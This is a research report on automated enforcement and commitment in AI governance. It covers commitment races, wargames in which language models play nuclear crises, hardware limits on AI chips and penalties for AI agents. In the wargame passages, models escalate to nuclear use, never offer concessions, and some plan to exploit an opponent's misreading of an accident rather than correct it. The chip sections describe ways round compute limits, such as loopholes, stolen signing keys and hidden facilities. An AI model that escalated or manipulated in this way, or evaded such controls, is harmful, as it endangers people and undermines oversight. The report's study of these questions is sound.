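|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
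| A has committed | A gets 5, B gets 1 | −10 each |

If A can see that B has committed, A does best to stay flexible and accept a payoff of 1. But A may have to decide before it finds out. If A thinks B has committed with probability p, committing is worth 5 − 15p to A and staying flexible is worth 3 − 2p, so A should commit whenever p is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. B can reason the same way. If each commits with probability 2/13, both do so about 2.4 per cent of the time and suffer the worst outcome.

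Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, called this problem "commitment races" in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. He was mainly concerned with advanced AI systems that choose actions by their consequences. Such a system can foresee that it will give way if it learns that its rival has already committed, so it has a reason to commit before it learns anything about the rival. Systems in this position therefore have a reason to commit while they know little, which is when a commitment is most likely to be a mistake.

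Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, replied that only a badly designed agent would give way just because another agent had committed first. He used a game in which two players split $10 and get nothing if they disagree. If $5 each is fair and one player demands $6, the other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so committing to it early gains nothing.

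This removes the reward for racing if both players know the policy and roughly agree on what is fair, which states in a territorial dispute seldom do. The policy also works by letting the deal fail about one time in six, which is tolerable when $10 is at stake but not when failure means war.

*Game Theory on the Blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models players who can use smart contracts to make binding public commitments. A single contract gives its owner the advantage of moving first. When there are two contracts, the first can make its behaviour depend on what the second commits to.

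A public blockchain makes players less likely to make conflicting commitments unknowingly, since it puts contracts in order and anybody can read the earlier ones. But committing early is still an advantage, so players still have a reason to rush. A contract can threaten only the assets it controls. Governments have no comparable public record of their military commitments, and they have good reasons not to create one.

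### Autonomous weapons and language models in simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory 2020 RAND report, drew on a wargame with AI and autonomous forces. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. A player who gives a machine more control to show resolve also leaves less time to correct a mistake. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A single wargame can show that these outcomes are possible, but not how often they would happen.

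Researchers have since put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, five models each played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted when. Those models are now several generations old.

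*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing how an error spreads. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 nuclear crises against one another or themselves, for 329 turns in all. Both sides moved at the same time, announcing an intention and then choosing an action that did not have to match it. The program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose move had changed knew it was an accident.

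Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident raised its lower choice to the maximum. In one of these games, it had chosen a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Some players planned to exploit the impression an accident had left rather than correct it, since an opponent who thought them reckless might back down.

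Threats in Payne's games usually provoked the other side instead of stopping it. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but never chose any of them. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, even though each side rated the other as highly credible.

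The study is often cited for a figure of 95 per cent, which in Payne's paper is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) likewise describes threats. Actual use was still common, with players using tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games, depending on the model.

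*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack an opponent who does nothing, and the worst is to be attacked while doing nothing. Four models played a total of 80 games of each version.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
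|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Players in this game cannot retaliate, so it provides evidence about the fear of being hit first, not about retaliation. Most attacks in the basic version came in the first round, before anyone had provoked them. When players could send messages, the share of games with an attack fell by about a third, even though players were free to lie. Language models can therefore respond to reassurance, whereas a simple automatic trigger would not.

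Small changes in the set-up can alter these results a great deal. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 study with a small model that had little safety training. When they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words asking it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and its nuclear actions fell to zero. Making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They tested only this model, with ten runs of each version.

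League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe wargames in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they cannot say whether the goal caused the nuclear use. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. But their result makes it risky to treat escalation as a fixed trait of the models.

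*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test. Eight models answered questions based on 151 scenarios, five times each, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, the great majority of them threats. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

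*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds and asked for a decision in the tenth. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues.

This inconsistency would make a language model a poor way to carry out a published threat, because the target could not work out what would trigger the response. A fixed rule would be consistent, but it could not account for an accident its designers had not foreseen.

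None of these studies can establish how often a real crisis would escalate, because no two nuclear-armed sides have fought a nuclear war against which to calibrate the results. Running the same model a thousand times makes an estimate precise but does not remove the model's bias. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. Most importantly, the models chose freely at each turn, and the experiments did not compare revocable automatic penalties with irrevocable ones, so they provide little evidence about irrevocability itself.

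### The sanctions that no veto could stop

States have used a nearly automatic penalty against one another at least once. In 2015 the UN Security Council endorsed a deal that lifted sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme. Under the "snapback" clause, any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief.

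Normally a permanent member of the Council can veto new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council had to vote for relief instead of punishment, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, while the United States, Britain or France could each block the relief alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes the clause as a self-executing punishment, but a government first had to decide to give notice, and only what followed was automatic.

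Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. From 2021 it enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that it was no longer a participant in the deal.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with international inspectors. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed terms for resuming inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

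On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A proposal by Russia and China to delay the sanctions by six months failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three European countries and later declared the inspection agreement void. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise that the sanctions were back in force.

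The clause failed to deter six years of violations, partly because Iran was already under heavy American sanctions while it still complied. Breaking the limits therefore added less to its punishment than the deal's designers had intended. The Europeans' reluctance to give notice also made the threat less certain. An automated system might have acted sooner, but it could not have restored the benefits that Iran had expected from complying.

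The threat may have worked better while it was pending. Iran offered some inspections during the 30 days and withdrew the offer after the penalty took effect. The June bombing makes it impossible to isolate the clause's effect, but the sequence fits Schelling's point that a threat loses its leverage once somebody carries it out.

Iran's immediate response to the sanctions was diplomatic, not military, so it was small in the reaction model's terms. But the sanctions also led to reduced access for inspectors, which made later violations harder to detect. The sanctions were also much easier to impose than to remove, since a new resolution to lift them would again be open to a veto by the United States, Britain or France.

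### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

One proposal for AI relies on a threat of attack instead of sanctions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. They argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before accepting either risk, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and believe it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

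They set out an escalation ladder, on which each step is more drastic than the last:

1. Spying on developers' communications, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
5. Attacks on many data centres at once, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

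The threat of sabotage is more believable than many threats of nuclear retaliation. Sabotage is a form of denial, so a state that truly feared a rival's project would want to carry it out. Sabotage is also hard to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

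A red line for AI is much less clear than one for nuclear use. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds and signalling intent among the problems that have no purely technical solution. A state may cross a vague line without knowing it, which is inadvertent escalation, but a precise line lets a state work just below it.

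Attacks are also easy to misread. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as useful cover for sabotage, but it may lead a developer to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, since a government that blames a software bug for a failed training run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. A cyberattack on a power plant might look like preparation for war, especially if the plant also supplies a city or a military base.

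Hendrycks and colleagues propose making every side's readiness for sabotage common knowledge, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied. These measures would help, but they require cooperation between states that are threatening each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build human-level AI, but they think carefully designed deterrence, alongside international cooperation, might be a better choice than racing.

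The proposal leaves each decision to attack with people. Automating that decision would add little credibility to the threat, because the attacker already has a reason to act. It would also require a machine to judge whether a project was dangerous, which is the hardest part of the problem. Speed is a weak argument for automation while training a leading model takes weeks or months, since officials have time to demand an explanation. The argument would be stronger if AI systems improved themselves so quickly that a project could become dangerous within days.

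Automating the defender's retaliation could be worse. If a state's systems retaliated whenever a training run failed suspiciously, an ordinary fault could start the exchange in the reaction model, and each side might believe the other had attacked first. The proposal also mentions joint off-switches, which would halt a project without an attack and so leave less to retaliate against.

### Automatic penalties against oneself

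Patell and Guest argue that if rivals expect the United States to develop overwhelmingly powerful AI, they may attack to prevent it. The United States could reduce their fear by showing that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival, a strategy that Patell and Guest call restraint.

A government's promise not to dominate its rivals is weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government would make it too. Spending money in advance to show good faith does not solve the problem. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained government and 40 to an aggressive one, which expects to gain another 30 by dominating its rivals later. The aggressive government would pay any sum that the restrained one would. But if each had to put down a deposit worth more than 30, which it would lose only by breaking its promise, even the aggressive government would do better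 to keep its word.

Powerful AI could make domination worth 300 instead of 30, so a deposit that looked enormous today would no longer matter. A government's intentions may also change once it has the power. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them after a violation. The United States could use the chips remotely in the meantime. But a state that was already attacking its rivals might also try to take the chips back by force.

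Two mechanisms are more speculative. An "active shield" is a weapon that works only in response to an attack. "Automatic degradation" would lock or destroy some of a state's own important assets, such as military data centres, if sensors detected that the state had struck first. This would punish the state that had agreed to the mechanism, so a correct response would give nobody else a new reason to retaliate.

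False triggers would still be dangerous. A state whose data centres had shut down by mistake would be weaker, and a rival might take the opportunity to attack. The rival could even cause the shutdown by faking evidence of a first strike. Deceiving a degradation system would mean faking an attack, whereas deceiving an active shield would mean hiding a real one. Patell and Guest think either could be easier, depending on the sensors. Forging a signed message is harder than blocking one, but fooling a radar or seismic sensor into a false detection may be easier than hiding a real attack from it.

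They leave open whether anyone should be able to stop the degradation, as the Security Council could have stopped snapback by voting to continue sanctions relief. A state with overwhelming power might use an override to escape the penalty, but without an override, a false trigger could be disastrous.

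## Could AI chips enforce compute limits automatically?

States might be able to limit AI development without threatening anyone's data centres if AI chips blocked forbidden calculations when someone tried to run them. Researchers call such a chip feature a hardware-enabled mechanism, a term that also covers features that only report how people use the chip.

These proposals target compute, the processing power used to build and run AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for targeting it. Outsiders can detect large training runs, because they need buildings full of equipment that draws a lot of power. Governments can deny people access to chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Compute is also easy to count, usually in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The EU's AI Act already presumes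 that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

### Four ways for a chip to refuse

The simplest design is an expiring licence, which allows a chip a set number of operations and stops it when they run out. The owner then needs a new licence from a regulator or treaty body. The licence can arrive on a physical medium, so the scheme, known as "offline licensing", also works in data centres with no internet connection. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later.

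A version in firmware, the chip's low-level software, would be quick to introduce but easier to tamper with. Ansari describes a tougher design by the researcher James Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential logic:

1. A block generates a random number.
2. The licensing authority signs that number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and tops up its allowance.
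4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip stops working properly.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

An allowance for each chip does not limit a whole training run, because an owner can combine chips. If every chip may perform 10^22 operations, an owner with 10,000 chips can perform 10^26, and an owner with 20,000 can perform twice that. The authority therefore has to know how many chips each owner has.

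**Remote disabling.** An authority could send a chip an order to stop, but such a system fails open, because the owner could unplug the network cable and keep using the chip. Most designs therefore fail closed, meaning that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. The authority can then disable it by sending nothing.

The permission can depend on where the chip is. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so it is hard to make a distant chip seem nearby, but a congested network could make a nearby chip fail the test.

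**Limits on connections.** Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Under one proposal, chips could communicate at full speed only within an approved group, and at less than one gigabyte a second with chips outside it. This limit is always on, and it leaves each chip working. However, it is becoming less useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites Google DeepMind research that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth once needed.

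*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, so it can inspect everything that enters or leaves and block whatever breaks its rules. It can also attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total for a model, even if thousands of chips worked on it.

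If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. Its makers could also have it destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. Blowing the fuses is the only response in these designs that is irrevocable in the sense that nobody can undo it.

| | Expiring licence | Location lock | Connection limit | FlexHEG with a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Use no more compute than the licence allows | Keep the chip in approved places | Do not build large clusters without approval | Do not train a model above a set amount of compute |
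| Sensor | A counter on the chip | Timed signals to trusted servers | A check of which chips are connected | The guarantee processor and its receipts |
| Trigger | The allowance reaches zero | The chip cannot prove where it is | A link leads outside the approved group | The total is about to pass the cap |
| Response | The chip stops or slows down | The chip stops | The link slows down | The chip blocks the run |
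| Who can override it? | Whoever signs licences | Whoever sets the approved places | Whoever approves groups, unless the limit is in the wiring | Whoever sets the rules, from the owner to a group of states |
| When a check cannot be completed | Fails closed once the allowance runs out | Fails closed | Slow links keep working | Fails closed if the firmware is out of date |

### The Compute Pause Button

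Al Ramiah and colleagues combine several of these mechanisms in a proposal for a global "Compute Pause Button", meant to halt all training above a compute threshold until the world is better prepared. Registries would track chips from the factory onward, and cloud companies would have to identify their large customers. Export controls and production limits would restrict supply. Chips would carry licences that an authority would renew automatically in normal times but could stop renewing in an emergency.

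The button works faster when licences are shorter. If licences run for 90 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, half the chips will still be running 45 days after renewals stop. With one-day licences, every chip would stop within a day, but a day-long breakdown of the renewal system would also stop every chip in the world.

The pause is automatic for the chip's owner, but the authority can end it at any time by resuming renewals, which weakens it as a commitment between states. Because a limit on compute works by denial, rivals have little reason to doubt that the limit will take effect, but more reason to fear that a government will quietly license its own developers. Removing the authority's power to resume renewals would help only with that fear, and sharing control of the licences might achieve the same.

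### How much of this exists?

Very little of the enforcement hardware exists. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The deployable ones are mostly administrative, such as export controls, physical inspections and cloud companies' power to suspend accounts. Software that checks a chip's location is near-term. Hardware off-switches and remote disabling still need research, and Ansari calls remote disabling politically speculative because few states would accept it. Connection limits inside the chip are also speculative.

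Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to reach data centres. Over those five and a half to eight years, the countries that now dominate chipmaking may lose some of their lead.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. In the arrangement they consider sufficient, however, the chips sit in monitored buildings, and somebody cuts the power as a last resort. Automatic controls on the chip would mainly make inspections cheaper and let permitted work continue, which is useful but falls short of a self-enforcing treaty.

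They expect such an agreement to break down first over undeclared chips, which would include many existing chips without any built-in limit. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because it needs unusually large cooling equipment, but a facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The table shows how long a hidden facility would need to reach different compute limits if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak.

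| H100s in the facility | Visibility from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles a hotel's or hospital's cooling plant | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable unless somebody conceals it | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

The strictest proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the loosest would ban those above 10^27. A determined violator could exceed the strictest limit by running a container of old chips for long enough.

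### A count of operations is a poor measure of danger

The rule behind these proposals is that nobody should build a dangerous AI system. No sensor can measure danger directly, so a set number of computing operations triggers enforcement instead.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That figure was the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. A chip that halted training at 10^26 operations would have let most of these models through, and any dangerous one among them would have been a missed violation.

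Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also stop more harmless ones. At a threshold of 10^24 operations, a chip might halt the training of a large but harmless translation or weather model. This would be a false trigger because the chip, though working as designed, would have stopped a model the rule wasn't meant to stop.

Two trends also push the right threshold in opposite directions. Ordinary models use more compute every year, so a fixed limit covers more of them, and some researchers have already recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. But better algorithms reduce the compute that each ability requires. If the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today will take fewer than 10^26 in just over two years.

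*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends tracking "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computation to account for better algorithms. AI companies have used it to decide when to test a model again. But a chip cannot calculate it, because the adjustment depends on comparing the finished model with earlier ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the threshold, guided by tests of the models' abilities. The chips would then have to accept new rules after their sale, which could let attackers or careless programmers introduce harmful ones.

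Developers can also exploit the threshold without breaking it. Ansari lists four loopholes that other researchers identified:

- fine-tuning an existing model, with the extra training kept below the limit;
- training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or otherwise reusing its abilities;
- training a model below the limit and enlarging it afterwards;
- using more compute when the model answers questions instead of when it learns.

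A developer's simplest response to a hard threshold is to stay just below it. A developer who had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could cut it by about a sixth, to 9.9 × 10^25. If algorithms improve at the rate above, two months of progress would make up the difference. Models would therefore tend to cluster just below the threshold, as taxpayers cluster just below an income at which the tax bill jumps.

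Such clustering makes measurement errors more serious. A meter that reads 2 per cent too high would put the legal run of 9.9 × 10^25 above 10^26 and stop it. Outsiders' estimates would be much less accurate. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, so a system that relied on them could have penalised a compliant company. This is a good argument for measuring compute on the chip. Regulators currently rely on figures that developers report themselves.

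Other sensors have different weaknesses. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody had tried to fool it. If it misclassified 5 per cent of training jobs and 5 per cent of other jobs, and 1 job in 100 was AI training, only about 16 per cent of the jobs it flagged would be AI training. The software also would not show whether the training was forbidden.

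### Lost servers, stolen keys and bad updates

A system that fails closed needs somebody to keep issuing permissions. With evenly spread 90-day licences, a three-day breakdown of the renewal system would stop about 3 per cent of chips. If owners could renew halfway through the term, no chip would stop unless the breakdown lasted more than 45 days. But a deliberate pause in renewals would also have no effect for the first 45 days.

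Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and every chip would accept them as genuine. A system designed to fail closed would then let everything through, perhaps without anybody noticing. Replacing the key could be difficult because Petrie's design builds it into the circuits, which protects it from tampering but also prevents anyone from changing it on chips already in use. If the same key also authorised software updates, the thief could disable the chips instead.

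The largest misfire might come from the authority's own engineers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows computers. The computers crashed because the update made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

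The computers failed together because they received the same file. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring guarantee processors to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or block their chips from operating. Owners could not decline an update they distrusted, and a global mandate would cover nearly all new AI chips instead of 1 per cent of computers. Repair could also be harder. A technician can start a crashed Windows machine in a special mode and delete the bad file, but opening a flexHEG enclosure to attempt a similar repair would set off its tamper response.

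Spreading updates out would help a great deal. If chips installed an update at times spread evenly over 90 days, and its makers withdrew it after 78 minutes, it would reach about 1 chip in 1,700. But this protects only against faults that show up immediately. A bug triggered on a certain date could reach every chip before it did any harm, and an urgent security fix could not wait 90 days.

### A switch in foreign hands

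A buyer who expected all new chips to carry these limits would have a reason to stockpile older ones. The stockpile would lose value as newer chips became faster, but it could remain useful while the mechanisms were still spreading. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips may already be impossible to trace to an owner.

A country could also make its own chips. An American switch works only in chips that people buy from American companies or their partners, so it would be in fewer chips if it frightened foreign customers away.

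China's reaction suggests that the fear is real. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls for tracking features and claims that remote shutdown was technically mature, but it published no evidence that the H20 had such a feature. Later that year it reportedly told large Chinese companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips. Beijing already wanted to promote domestic chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext, but the American proposals made it easier to believe.

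Nvidia rejected the idea as well. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the stolen-key problem supports his point about hackers.

In a crisis, a country whose armed forces or power grid depended on foreign-licensed chips could lose the use of those chips when it most needed them. It would know when the licences expired, and the fear of losing the chips would give it a reason to act before then, just as a country with missiles in vulnerable silos has a reason to launch them before they are destroyed. Even an accidental server failure could look like an attack during a crisis.

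### What Congress is considering

American legislators have so far moved toward tracking AI chips rather than disabling them. Before introducing a bill in May 2025, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules requiring chips to report their location and preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. The resulting Chip Security Act concentrates on location. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose signals from the chip, inspections or other methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived.

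In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites working prototypes on H100 chips.

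By early December the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release the text within days. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Beijing had denounced all three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

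Nvidia's position has shifted too. On 30 November it announced that foreign firms renting out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that people smuggle computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

With location tracking, people still decide what to do about a missing chip, so a wrong location would start an inquiry instead of shutting down a data centre. But the same channel could later be used to grant or withhold permission for chips to run, and foreign buyers have only an American promise that it will not be.

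### Shared keys, local rules and slower chips

Supporters of stronger mechanisms have answers to some of these objections, such as sharing control. Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states set a flexHEG's rules together, and they want the whole design open to inspection so that rivals could trust it.

The voting rule then matters a great deal. If renewals require every state's consent, any one state can shut down the whole world's chips by refusing, but if disabling a chip requires every state's consent, any state can protect its own violators. Suppose five governments sign renewals and each is unavailable or unwilling 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Requiring all five signatures would block 23 per cent of renewals, while requiring only three would block about 0.1 per cent. In a real dispute, though, allies would probably refuse together. Nobody has yet designed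 a voting arrangement of this kind in detail.

Another option is to put the rule in the chip without a remote switch. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They also discuss "irrevocably allowed workloads", uses of a chip that no later rule could forbid. Such a guarantee makes a promise irrevocable rather than a penalty, and could reassure a hospital or a foreign government. But a fixed list would also protect any use that later turned out to be dangerous. A chip with no update channel would be safe from a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, but its original threshold could not be changed.

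Local rules would also work on actors that threats do not deter, such as Petrie and colleagues' examples of terrorists who do not care about punishment and powerful states that can resist it. A chip that cannot run the calculation stops both, unless they can get a different chip or defeat the enclosure. Ansari doubts that any enclosure can keep out a determined state and would settle for one that reliably shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. People would then have to decide how to respond.

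A third suggestion is to slow chips down instead of stopping them. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A 90-day training run would then take almost 25 years, so the limit would still hold. The owner could use the remaining speed to save work and show that the expiry was a mistake. But 1 per cent would be almost useless to a business whose customers expect an answer within seconds. A cut to half speed would keep many services going but would only double the length of a forbidden run.

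## Should AI agents be cut off or fined automatically?

A limit on chips would not stop an AI agent from emptying a bank account if the agent needs little computing power. Automatic enforcement is appealing for agents because there may be too many of them, acting too fast, for people to supervise. If 10,000 agents each take one action a second, they take 36 million actions an hour. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action can check 360 an hour, or 1 in 100,000. Hammond and colleagues add that people can run agents remotely and easily create or destroy them, so other parties may have little reason to trust the agents.

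### Who bears the penalty?

Researchers have proposed four main responses to an agent that breaks a rule: revoking the credentials that prove its identity and permissions, freezing its payments, isolating it, and taking a deposit that its operator posted in advance. For isolation, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests separate "agent channels". If a malicious message were spreading from agent to agent, an online service could close the agents' channel and keep serving its human customers.

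| Response | Who bears the cost? | Can they change their behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | The operator and its customers | The operator can, but it may find a new identity cheaper |
| Freeze payments | The operator and everybody it owes | The operator can; its creditors cannot |
| Close an agent channel | Every agent on the channel and its users | Mostly not |
| Take a deposit | The operator, or whoever posted the deposit for it | The operator can |

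A penalty deters only if it reaches somebody who responds to it. An agent may take a published penalty into account when it plans, but it doesn't learn from being switched off. Its operator can start another copy of the same model, with the same tendencies and no memory of the ban. Cutting off an agent therefore mainly stops it from acting, which is still worthwhile if it is in the middle of a theft.

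Suppose a violation earns the operator $50 and a new identity costs $5. Even if revocation were certain, the operator would come out $45 ahead. A $500 deposit would deter the operator if the violation raised the chance of losing the deposit by more than 10 percentage points.

Chan and colleagues would make fresh starts harder by linking each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its driver. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) goes further and lists permanent loss of an owner's right to deploy new agents as a penalty. That penalty would fall on someone who can respond to it, but it would punish large operators for their size, because an owner of 1,000 agents is far more likely than an owner of one to suffer at least one false trigger.

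### What already operates

Most mechanisms for revoking an agent's identity are still only proposals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues these credentials to agents. Without a central provider, there is also no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem but work poorly for long-running agents. *Beyond DNS* (2025) proposes combining expiry dates with revocation lists that other agents would check. Several of the agent-specific standards cited in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) are still drafts.

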